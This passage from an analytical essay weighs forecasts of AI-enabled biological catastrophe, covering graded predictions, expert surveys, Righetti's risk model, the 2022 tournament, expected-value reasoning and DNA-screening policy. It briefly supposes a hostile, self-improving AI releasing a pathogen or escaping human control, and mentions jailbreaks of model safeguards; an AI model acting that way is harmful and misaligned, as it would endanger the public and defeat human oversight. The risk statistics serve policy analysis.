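Whether that forecast came true depends on what counts as support. OpenAI's precautionary "High" designation in July 2025 and the beginners' written scores in Zhang and colleagues' study suggest that it was about right, while Active Site's trial suggests that it was too early. A forecaster who gives a median date sees an even chance of a later arrival, so a delay of a few months would be a very small error.

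The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has made some of the best-known predictions about medicine. He expects AI to speed up biological research so much that, around 2030, people who look after their health will reach "longevity escape velocity", when medical progress adds more than a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.

The date hasn't arrived, but it is already clear that the forecast will be hard to grade. National life expectancy is a poor test, because it can rise by more than a year in a year without any progress against ageing. In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose by 1.1 years in 2022 because far fewer people were dying of COVID-19. Kurzweil's claim is also limited to diligent people, whom no official statistics cover. In 2035 a sceptic could point to national figures, while a supporter could reply that diligent people were doing very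 well and that only time would show how long they would live.

### How far the pattern goes

The graded forecasts suggest that AI passed computer-based tests sooner than forecasters expected, while practical help in the laboratory came more slowly. This is plausible, since a better model doesn't by itself make a beginner better at lab work.

But it depends on only one test and one trial. The institute heard about the trial in August 2025, four months after the o3 result, so the people who predicted the trial may have known that experts had just underestimated AI, and overcorrected. Nobody seems to have asked them about this. If they did overcorrect, the two errors are evidence about how forecasters react to surprises as well as about AI.

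Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress on written tests outside biology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted that the best AI model would score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50.3%. Forecasts in his follow-up contest for 2023 were also too low.

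Not every group has made this mistake. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey in which AI experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years after the survey, its author judged their overall performance "just right", but admits that deciding whether AI has reached a milestone is subjective. Surprises also attract more attention than accurate forecasts, so the examples people remember probably exaggerate how often experts are too cautious.

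Practical help has tended to arrive more slowly, but this part of the pattern has exceptions too. Cai (2025) reports in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that his team tested AI-written procedures in a laboratory and confirmed that they worked. AI could therefore give some practical help by 2025, although a beginner might still have failed to follow the procedures.

AI's help with laboratory work may not keep improving slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models' performance jumped once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as the models grew. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Something similar could happen in the laboratory if, for instance, a small change in how models ask beginners for information removed a common cause of failure.

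### What makes a forecast credible

Amodei's warning would have been easy to grade if he had said in 2023 that there was, for example, a 40% chance that a trial would show a specific result by July 2026. The trial would have 320 beginners in each group, and the result would be that a model without safeguards at least doubled the share who could complete a set of harmless virus tasks, compared with the internet alone. The 40% is invented, but this version has a defined test, a date and a stated probability. A forecaster who used it couldn't later switch from laboratory results to written scores, ask for another three years, or claim that "substantial" meant something smaller.

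A forecast stated as a probability can also be scored. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the trial found no doubling, a forecast of 40% would score 0.4² = 0.16 and a forecast of 90% would score 0.9² = 0.81.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so their record matters. If someone has made fifty predictions at 40% and about twenty came true, their next 40% prediction deserves some trust. The record should cover similar questions if possible. The institute chose its superforecasters for their success in geopolitical tournaments. That experience may have helped them with the beginners' trial, but it did not help much with the virology test, where they, like the experts, expected AI to take until about 2030.

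A forecast can meet all of these conditions and still be of little use to someone worried about an attack, because the test may be only loosely connected to practice. CASP was closely connected, since biologists wanted to know the shapes of proteins and the contest compared each prediction with a measured shape. The VCT is much less so. The Center for AI Safety, which helped to build the test, took the 2025 results to suggest that AI had surpassed human experts in "practical virology knowledge" (*An Expert Virology Benchmark*). That may be true, but knowledge is the easier part to test. SecureBio, the test's other main developer, says in *2025 in Review* that how scores translate into real-world risk is an open question.

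Writing more practical questions may not be enough to close the gap. According to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, models are reaching the top of even the biology tests carefully designed around practical laboratory skills, and it is still hard to know what the scores imply. Epoch AI adds that companies publish so little about most of their other biological tests that outsiders can't tell what those tests measure. So only the company that runs a private test can check a forecast that a model will pass it, even if the forecast gives a date and a probability.

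By these standards, the forecasts for repeats of Active Site's trial are among the better ones available. They give numbers for 2026 and 2030, they come partly from people with a forecasting track record, and the trial involves physical work. Their main weakness is that they can't be checked unless somebody repeats the trial.

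## Estimates of the chance of a biological catastrophe

Forecasts of an outbreak are much harder to check than forecasts of a test score, so it matters how people arrived at them. The main estimates come from two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, a tournament it ran in 2022, and Righetti's model of attacks by individuals and very small groups.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
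| 2025 survey, experts | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% |
| Later survey, after the Active Site trial | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | 0.2% |
| Lone-attacker model, without advanced AI help | Epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, started by one to five people | Any one year | 0.15% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 4% |
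| 2022 tournament, biorisk experts | The same | By 2100 | 10.25% |

The first three figures cover different events. Righetti leaves out states, larger groups and accidents, but he counts epidemics a tenth the size of a biological catastrophe. The surveys include every human cause, and the later one also counts outbreaks that do enough economic damage, whatever the death toll. A 2026 survey of 272 researchers by MIT's FutureTech research group doesn't belong in the table because its category covers AI-enabled weapons in general.

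### Where the 0.3% comes from

The 2025 figure is the median of the probabilities that respondents gave the institute, not the result of a formula. Of the 46 experts, 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. For each of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, the experts also estimated the risk in 2028 if AI had reached it by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5% for several of these, including matching the best team of virologists on the VCT. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

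The two figures can be checked against each other. A person's overall forecast should equal the average of their forecasts with and without the capability, weighted by how likely they think the capability is. If q is that likelihood and x is the risk without the capability, then

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × x.

If q is 10%, x is about 0.17%. If q is 20%, x is zero. Anyone who gave both figures and was consistent must therefore have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of matching the virologists by early 2026. That limit fits the panel's belief that AI wouldn't match them until after 2030.

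The 2025 panel raised its estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% for the case where AI matched the virologists, which OpenAI's o3 did in April 2025. That result was already public when forecasters in the later survey gave their first median for 2028, which was again 0.3%. They were a different sample, which may explain part of the difference. The 2025 panel may also have treated a high score as a sign that AI was improving unexpectedly fast at everything, including practical work. By the later survey, people could see what else a model with that score could and couldn't do.

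Another reason to be wary of the 1.5% is that the same experts gave a slightly lower median risk, 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That would be far more alarming than a high score on a written test. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests that respondents didn't keep their answers to different questions consistent.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts expected two safeguards together to bring the risk close to its baseline. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. It fell to 0.4% if the law also required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, and developers kept their best models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). That removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. However,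 the experts were judging measures that worked largely as intended, and no general law now stops a developer from releasing a powerful model for anyone to download.

### What the laboratory trial changed

Forecasters disagreed widely around the median of 0.3%. In the later survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. Righetti found that the 2025 survey's answers about laboratory success also ranged over several orders of magnitude.

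The choice between a median and an average matters a great deal. Suppose five forecasters answer 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, but the average is about 1.3%, and the 5% answer accounts for about four-fifths of it. The median limits the effect of one wild answer, but the average is better if the most worried forecaster might know something the others don't.

After learning that AI had given beginners no clear advantage in Active Site's trial, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes are small for such a surprising result, but beginners are only one source of the risk. The trial provided no evidence about state programmes or accidents in professional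 laboratories.

The institute's "human-caused" outbreaks include accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and the survey doesn't separate the two. The 0.2% is therefore an upper limit on the probability the median forecaster should give to a deliberate attack.

The historical rate of accidents is disputed because COVID-19 and an influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 may each have started in a laboratory. The 1977 strain probably killed several hundred thousand people. If neither came from an accident, there have been no known human-caused outbreaks of this size in the roughly 80 years since the Second World War. If one did, the rate is 1 in 80, or 1.25% a year, and if both did, it is 2.5%. Even a 30% chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, with no chance that the 1977 strain did, gives 0.3 ÷ 80, or nearly 0.4% a year. To reach 0.2%, a forecaster has to think that a laboratory origin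 is quite unlikely or that laboratories have become safer.

### Inside Righetti's model

Righetti's model is easier to examine because he states its inputs. He sorts potential attackers into three groups and multiplies the number of people in each by the chance of success at every stage.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
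| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the obstacles outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

For the PhDs, this gives 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000,000, or about a 0.6% chance of a completed attack each year. The other groups add about 0.2 percentage points, bringing the total to about 0.8%. Righetti then assumes that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, which gives 0.16%, close to his published 0.15%. Nearly three-quarters of this risk comes from the PhDs, the smallest group.

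In Righetti's main AI scenario, a randomised study finds that AI raises science graduates' success rate at making a virus from 1% to 11%, and a second study finds that AI also helps such people write satisfactory attack plans. He then adjusts several other inputs by judgement. The next table applies the changes one after another, using his rounded inputs.

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
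|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Other people's success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| People without a biology PhD become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The final figure is again close to the published 1.05%, but the trial result accounts for only about a third of the increase. The rest comes from Righetti's views about whom else AI would help and how many more people it would tempt to try. The increase in the number of people tempted adds 0.45 percentage points on its own, and no laboratory trial could measure it.

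AI's help with planning doesn't change any of the inputs to Righetti's estimate. He thinks the people who could do the laboratory work only with AI's help would be less capable than those who can already do it, and therefore worse at everything else. He assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly make up for this, so he leaves the 26% unchanged.

Active Site's trial gives some idea of how far mid-2025 models were from this scenario. AI would raise success on the three central tasks by ten percentage points, from 6.6% to about 17%, only if its true effect were near the top of the trial's confidence interval. Those tasks are only part of the work in Righetti's hypothetical trial.

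### Which inputs are guesses

The numbers of people are the most solid inputs because they start from American data on degrees and wealth, though Righetti had to use some judgement to scale them up to the rest of the world.

When he wrote, nobody had published a trial of beginners' laboratory success. Some of the experts he interviewed thought someone with a biology PhD would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. His estimate also depends on how long people would keep trying. He assumes that the number who persist halves each time the required effort doubles, so about a third of those willing to spend a month would last three months, and 8% would last a year. He based this assumption mainly on terrorism cases and the 2025 survey, and checked it against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. If he is right,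 AI would add most to the risk by making success possible within the first few months, before most people gave up.

The estimate of how many people have a motive to attack is the weakest input. Righetti judged that about two people in 30 years might have used a contagious disease if they could, which he converted to about 0.01 per million science graduates a year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents gave him 0.1 per million. He chose a value between the two, 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. The public record may also be badly incomplete. Some specialists told him that, for one poison, the true number of people intending an attack in the United States was more than 30 times the official figure.

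Righetti also assumes that biology PhDs are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates, because they know more about the possibility and have a better chance of success. Amodei, by contrast, suspects that skilled people are less inclined to kill. If everyone were equally inclined to try, at 0.03 per million, the model's baseline would fall to about 0.07%, but the three improvements in laboratory success would multiply it by nine, compared with about four under Righetti's assumption. Assuming equal inclination therefore lowers the estimate of today's risk but raises the estimate of how much AI multiplies it.

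The 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is based on three rough probabilities whose product is 16%. Righetti based these largely on private conversations and understandably withheld some of the reasoning because it was sensitive, so outsiders have to take the number on trust.

### How many deaths the model implies

In the main AI scenario, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase of 12,000. Dividing that by the 0.9-point increase in the chance of an epidemic gives

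12,000 ÷ 0.009 = about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic.

The rounded figures of 0.15% and 1.0% give 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, but Righetti's stated input is 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to ten million.

The difference arises because his headline death figures are medians from thousands of simulations, in which every input varies within its range, while "expected deaths" normally means the average. Most simulations give fairly low death figures and a few give very high ones, so the average is well above the median. If the results are roughly lognormal, as skewed quantities like these often are, his published ranges imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year without AI's help and 58,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000.

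This affects one of the report's policy conclusions. Righetti values each death at about $8.75 million, so 12,000 deaths amount to $105 billion, just above the $100 billion threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. If AI didn't make anyone more likely to try, the increase would be about 6,500 deaths, or $57 billion, which is below the threshold. If Righetti had used averages, the harm would be far above the threshold in both cases.

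Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. An online abstract of the report gives 0.1% and 0.6% as its main result, with about 10,000 expected deaths, so readers may see either set of numbers quoted as his. The reviewers' agreement is reassuring, but they had read his analysis first. Righetti also used the 2025 survey to set several inputs, so his model does not independently confirm it.

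Righetti's second AI scenario is closer to what people who worry about self-improving AI have in mind. In it, AI also helps discover a virus likely to cause an epidemic on the scale of COVID-19. This raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but it raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000. On these assumptions, AI that helps discover such a virus makes epidemics deadlier, whereas AI that coaches people to make known viruses mostly makes epidemics more frequent.

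### Forecasts that run to 2100

Forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament extended much further into the future. Participants forecast alone, then joined teams and tried to persuade each other. In their arguments about engineered disease, they considered factors such as the cost of biological weapons, the difficulty of aiming them and how much easier technology would make them to produce.

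The superforecasters put the chance of an outbreak that kills more than 80 million people at 4% over 78 years, and the experts put it at 10.25%. Spread evenly, those are about 0.05% and 0.14% a year. The later survey's estimate for human-caused outbreaks that kill 100,000 people was 0.2%. If that and the experts' 0.14% were both right, most human-caused outbreaks that killed 100,000 people would go on to kill 80 million. That is hard to believe, so at least one of the estimates is probably wrong for the near term.

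Part of the explanation may be that forecasters expected the yearly risk to change over time, which a single average for the century hides. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 into yearly rates. For example, if someone gives a 1% chance of an event by 2030 and 5% by 2050, the chance of one between 2030 and 2050, given none before, is 1 − 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 4%. Over 20 years, that is about 0.2% a year. On this kind of calculation, the experts expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to nearly double after 2030, rising by 0.17 percentage points, and to decline after 2050.

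The tournament's own answers are also hard to reconcile. The median biorisk expert expected no biological weapon to kill 100,000 people by 2050, whether a state or anyone else used it. The superforecasters, who were less worried about catastrophe overall, expected 0.15 such events from states and 0.038 from other attackers. Together, these average almost 0.7% a year over 28 years, more than twice the 2025 survey's figure.

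*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways an outbreak could start. Or the experts may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself. If so, the gap between their answers would roughly indicate how much they feared the scenario in *AI 2027*. But nobody asked them about this, and they might have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

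The superforecasters thought states were about four times as likely as other attackers to cause an attack of this size. Even a careful model of lone attackers may therefore omit most of the risk.

There are also good reasons to give the tournament's most extreme figures little weight. Only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the final survey on catastrophe and extinction. In reply to a reader of the post that Bridget Williams co-wrote, the team said the biorisk experts were probably more worried than a typical group of health security specialists would be. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell roughly tenfold over the few months of the tournament, which suggests that the estimate is unreliable.

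### Warnings whose dates have passed

People predicted biological attacks long before they worried about chatbots. According to Righetti, experts surveyed in 2005 for the American senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Whether one happened depends on whether the chlorine truck bombs that insurgents used in Iraq in 2007 count, but no biological attack came close to a catastrophe.

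In December 2008 a commission created by the US Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent gave a firmer warning. It said that unless the world acted urgently, terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission thought they were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack took place in that period. In 2013 people sent letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and other officials, but nobody died.

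One missed forecast slightly above 50% is only mild evidence of bad judgement. The warning may have prevented the attack by prompting action, but this is harder to argue because in January 2010 the commission gave the US government a failing grade for its preparations against biological attack. The commission's forecast covered any use of such a weapon, which is much more likely than an attack that kills 100,000 people.

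The astronomer Martin Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event by 2020, and in 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him. COVID-19 easily caused that many casualties within the bet's dates, but the winner is still unclear because it depends on whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. In January 2025, the CIA said a laboratory origin was more likely, but with low confidence. That June, a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin.

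Later forecasting questions handle the problem in different ways. The tournament's organisers planned to ask experts how likely a given outbreak was to have come from a laboratory. The scoring wouldn't require certainty, because a 30% chance would count as 0.3 of an event. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) counts an event only if there is a broad scientific consensus and at least two official declarations, or a credible confession. It excludes diseases that already exist outside laboratories, so it wouldn't count the deliberate release of a natural virus, which the institute's surveys would count as human-caused.

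### Why waiting won't settle it

If one person puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the first would expect about a 3% chance of at least one over ten years (1 − 0.997¹⁰), and the second about 14% (1 − 0.985¹⁰). Both would think a decade without one was by far the most likely outcome. After such a decade, someone who had initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be right would still give the higher one a 47% chance.

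Each quiet year favours the lower estimate by a factor of 0.997 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.012. For ten-to-one evidence, those factors have to multiply to 10, which takes

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.012 = about 190 years.

An outbreak would be much more informative, because the higher estimate makes one five times as likely in any given year. It would offset the evidence from about 133 years without one. But learning from an outbreak defeats the purpose of the forecast. The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant for two centuries, which neither side believes.

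Smaller events could provide evidence sooner. The tournament's biorisk experts expected about 3.4 biological weapons attacks that killed at least 1,000 people between 2022 and 2050. At a steady pace, about 1.7 would occur by 2036, and the chance of none would be about 18%. Records of failed and foiled plots would help even more, because the number of people who try is the input Righetti knows least about. Police and intelligence agencies have better records of those plots than the public does.

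### Which figures deserve more weight

The later survey's 0.2% is probably the best single estimate of the near-term chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. Its forecasters had seen the results of a real laboratory trial, and many had a record of accurate forecasting. But they disagreed so widely that 0.02% or 1% would also be defensible. Righetti's model covers only one kind of attacker, so it is less suitable for estimating the total risk than for working out how new evidence should change an estimate. The tournament's extinction figures deserve the least weight.

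Relative differences between scenarios may be more reliable than any of these absolute estimates. If Righetti has overestimated everyone's motive tenfold, his baseline and his AI scenario are both ten times too high, but the increase from one to the other is still sevenfold. Similarly, a survey respondent who overestimates the danger of biological weapons in general may still judge correctly which developments would increase it.

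The forecasts based on practical skill agree fairly well. In the later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how the risk would change if a repeat of Active Site's trial found higher success among people with AI. The median forecast of the yearly risk was 0.3% if 5% of them completed the central tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Each percentage-point rise in the beginners' success rate therefore adds about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk. The 2025 experts' forecast for the case where half of non-experts could make a virus implies almost the same slope. In Righetti's model, each percentage-point rise in the graduates' success rate directly adds about 0.03 points, or 0.09 with all his other adjustments. The tasks and death thresholds differ, and Righetti's inputs partly come from the 2025 survey. Still, these slopes are within a factor of five of each other,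 while individual forecasts of the overall risk differ by a factor of hundreds.

This makes the forecasts more useful for choosing between safeguards than for deciding how much to spend on them. The 2025 experts thought that screening and better-protected models would together cut the risk by about two-thirds if AI had made virus production much easier. Counting only 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that would save at least 850 expected lives a year if their 1.25% estimate is right, but 85 if the true risk is ten times lower.

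## How to weigh present evidence against long-run scenarios

A laboratory trial provides real but narrow evidence. Scenarios about self-improving AI involve far more harm, but nobody can test them yet. Comparing the two takes some arithmetic, and the first step is to work out how much a single trial should change anyone's mind.

### What one trial can change

In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 77 beginners with AI completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If p is the true success rate with AI, the probability of exactly four successes is proportional to

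p⁴ × (1 − p)⁷³.

This is the likelihood of p, and comparing it at different values of p shows which ones fit the result better.

| True success rate with AI | Uplift | Chance of exactly 4 successes in 77 | Odds in favour of no uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | None | 18% | – |
| 9.2% | 1.4 times | 8% | 2 to 1 |
| 13.2% | 2 times | 1.3% | 13 to 1 |
| 25% | 3.8 times | 0.0004% | 44,000 to 1 |

Someone who had considered 25% ten times as likely as 6.6% should now consider it about 4,400 times less likely than 6.6%. But someone who had considered 9.2% and 6.6% equally likely should still give 9.2% about a one-in-three chance.

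The table overstates the odds against a doubling because it treats 6.6% as the exact success rate without AI, when that figure comes from only five successes. The combined results of the two groups favour no uplift (5.9% in both groups) over a doubling from 4% without AI to 8% with it by only about 2.6 to 1. The trial therefore rules out large uplift for those models and people, but it barely tests modest uplift.

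Large uplift would matter much more. The forecasters who studied the trial thought each extra percentage point of success would add roughly 0.02 points to the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. If so, a success rate of 25% would add nearly 0.4 points, more than doubling their estimate of the risk, while a rate of 9.2% would add about 0.05 points. If each outbreak killed a million people, even the smaller increase would mean about 500 expected deaths a year, so modest uplift is not harmless.

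### How fast the evidence ages

The participants used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. The odds of 44,000 to 1 apply to today's models only if they help beginners about as much as the old ones did.

Suppose that after the trial someone was 99% sure that the 2025 models gave no large uplift, and thought there was a 10% chance every six months that new models would begin to. By the end of 2026, after three such periods, their confidence that the newest models gave no large uplift should have fallen to 0.99 × 0.9³, or about 72%. If a far larger trial in 2025 had made them 99.99% sure, that figure would still be only 73%. A new trial every six months would therefore be more useful than one enormous trial.

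The 10% is invented, and it may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models avoid several of the mistakes that misled the participants. Models can also become more useful after release. According to METR, outside developers could take months to build the tools that get the most out of a model, and the participants may have had too little time to learn to use theirs well.

Other findings stay valid longer. The trial also measured how well beginners do with only the internet, which experts had disagreed about, and new models don't change that result. Evidence about motives probably ages slowly too. A finding of large uplift would also last, since later models seldom lose abilities, but a finding of little uplift can be outdated by the next release.

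But trials of this kind are weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Four successes in 77 are about as likely whether or not one will happen in 2030, so the result should hardly change anyone's estimate of its probability. The lack of experiments on superintelligence is not evidence against the danger either, because there would be none yet even if the danger were real.

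### Which route is more likely?

The 2025 survey's estimates for a human-caused epidemic, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, come to about 3% and 14% over a decade. Take these as the low and high estimates for misuse. Suppose also that the chance of an intelligence explosion in that decade is 20%. This is only an illustration, since forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive differ by decades. The explosion is then the likelier route to a biological catastrophe only if it leads to one at least

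3% ÷ 20% = 15%

of the time on the low estimate, or 14% ÷ 20% = 70% on the high one. The answer changes a lot with the chance of an explosion.

| Chance of an explosion | How often it must cause a catastrophe if misuse risk is 3% | If misuse risk is 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | More than 100%, so impossible |
| 20% | 15% | 70% |
| 50% | 6% | 28% |

A figure of 70% would be hard to defend, because people might keep control of the AI, a hostile AI might use some other weapon, and better medicine might stop an outbreak. Someone who finds *AI 2027* plausible could reasonably put it at 15%.

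But the comparison favors the misuse camp, because the survey's figures include laboratory accidents and attacks that would happen without any AI. If existing AI accounted for 1 of the 3 percentage points, an intelligence explosion with a 20% chance of happening would add more risk than existing AI if it caused a catastrophe more than 5% of the time.

### Counting deaths instead

So far an outbreak that kills 100,000 people has counted the same as one that kills everybody, but counting expected deaths gives a different answer. If an outbreak caused by misuse kills a million people on average, a round number close to what Righetti's figures imply, then a risk of 3% to 14% over the decade means 30,000 to 140,000 expected deaths.

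Now suppose that one explosion in a hundred leads to human extinction through disease. With eight billion people alive, that makes

0.2 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 16 million expected deaths,

more than a hundred times the higher figure for misuse. The explosion would cause more expected deaths than misuse even if it led to extinction only once in 11,000 times, or once in 53,000 times on the lower estimate for misuse.

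Misuse could also kill far more than a million people. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the biologist Steph Guerra, notes that the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million. If one misuse outbreak in a hundred killed 70 million, expected deaths on the higher estimate would rise from 140,000 to about 238,000. The explosion would still cause more expected deaths if it had a 1 in 6,700 chance of leading to extinction.

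Two people could accept every number here and still disagree about the main danger if one ranks the routes to catastrophe by their probability and the other by expected deaths. Anyone who also counts the people who would never be born after extinction will put even more weight on an intelligence explosion.

### Should a tiny chance of extinction dominate?

Multiplying probabilities by deaths can lead to uncomfortable conclusions. Suppose one programme removes 1% of the misuse risk and another removes 1% of the risk of extinction from an intelligence explosion. The comparison here uses the higher estimate for misuse and assumes that an intelligence explosion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction.

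| Programme | Chance that it prevents a disaster | Deaths prevented if it does | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1 in 700 | 1 million | 1,400 |
| Explosion | 1 in 5 million | 8 billion | 1,600 |

The explosion programme has a slightly higher expected value, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. If the possible harm were a thousand times greater, the programme would have the higher expected value even at odds of 1 in 5 billion. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that any chance, however small, of a large enough prize or disaster outweighs any modest certainty. Many people think a theory that implies this must be wrong.

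Hayden Wilkinson disputes that in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that every way of avoiding fanaticism has worse consequences. For example, someone who ignores any risk below one in a million would treat a risk just above that line as very serious and one just below it as nothing, although the two are almost the same.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reach a less settled conclusion. They imagine someone with a good chance of a prize who can repeatedly trade it for a slightly smaller chance of a far bigger one. Each trade looks sensible, but if each keeps 99.9% of the previous chance, 10,000 trades leave about 1/22,000 of the original chance. The person can accept this result, refuse an enormous gain at some point to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is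 better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unpalatable.

The paradox may matter less here than it seems. If an intelligence explosion has a 20% chance of happening and would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, the overall chance is 1 in 50,000, which is small but not absurd. Engineers build some large dams to survive a flood expected once in 10,000 years. Truly tiny probabilities arise mainly when people consider what one donation or programme could change, or when they cite the enormous number of people who might live in the future to justify acting on a very small chance.

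Ignoring small probabilities would also weaken the case for preventing misuse. In Righetti's model, the chance that any particular science graduate tries to start an epidemic in a given year is about 3 in 100 million. A rule that ignored risks that small would rule out each potential attacker individually, even though the danger comes from their combined risk.

### How far to trust an untested number

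A more practical objection is that no measurement supports the one-in-a-hundred estimate for extinction. A standard statistical remedy for such an uncertain estimate is shrinkage, which moves it towards a prior, meaning what we would have believed without the argument for the estimate. The less reliable the argument, the further the estimate moves. Thorstad's advice to lower our estimates because so many earlier warnings failed is an informal version of shrinkage.

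Suppose the prior for extinction after an explosion is one in a million, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of a factor of ten. An argument for one in a hundred might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. On a logarithmic scale the prior is −6 and the argument's estimate is −2. Their uncertainties are 1 and 2, so the argument gets a weight of 1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.2. The combined estimate is

0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−6) = −5.2,

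or about 1 in 160,000. That is well below the level at which the explosion would cause more expected deaths than misuse.

But 1 in 160,000 is a median, and expected deaths depend on the average. The combined estimate is still uncertain by a factor of about eight, and the higher possible values pull the average up to about 1 in 19,000. With a 20% chance of an explosion, that gives 84,000 expected deaths, in the middle of the range for misuse. Shrinkage has cut the original estimate of 16 million by a factor of about 190, and the two routes now look similar in expected deaths.

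The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the combined estimate would be about 40 times higher, and the explosion would again account for the most expected deaths, about 3.3 million. Thorstad would choose a low prior because large, scattered species rarely die out. A critic could reply that natural extinctions are the wrong comparison because no species has faced something far more intelligent that wanted to wipe it out, but neither side has data on that case.

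We should also shrink estimates of misuse, but usually by less, because more evidence supports them. Researchers have counted past attacks and tested people in laboratories. Shrinking estimates mainly prevents a single impressive argument from determining our conclusion, and it doesn't justify treating an untested risk as zero.

### Measures that help on either view

Some decisions don't depend on how we weigh present evidence against long-run scenarios. Screening DNA orders, for example, would obstruct a hostile AI as well as a human attacker, unless the AI already controlled the suppliers or the government.

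On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter screening policy, NSTM-6. It replaces an April 2024 framework that had already made federal research funding conditional on how recipients bought synthetic DNA, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. A May 2025 executive order had told agencies to revise or replace that framework, and the new policy came 15 months after the order's deadline.

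NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes new rules that require anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The benchtop machines must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

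The policy mainly changes enforcement. Suppliers used to vouch for themselves, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, will now test them and their screening systems. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

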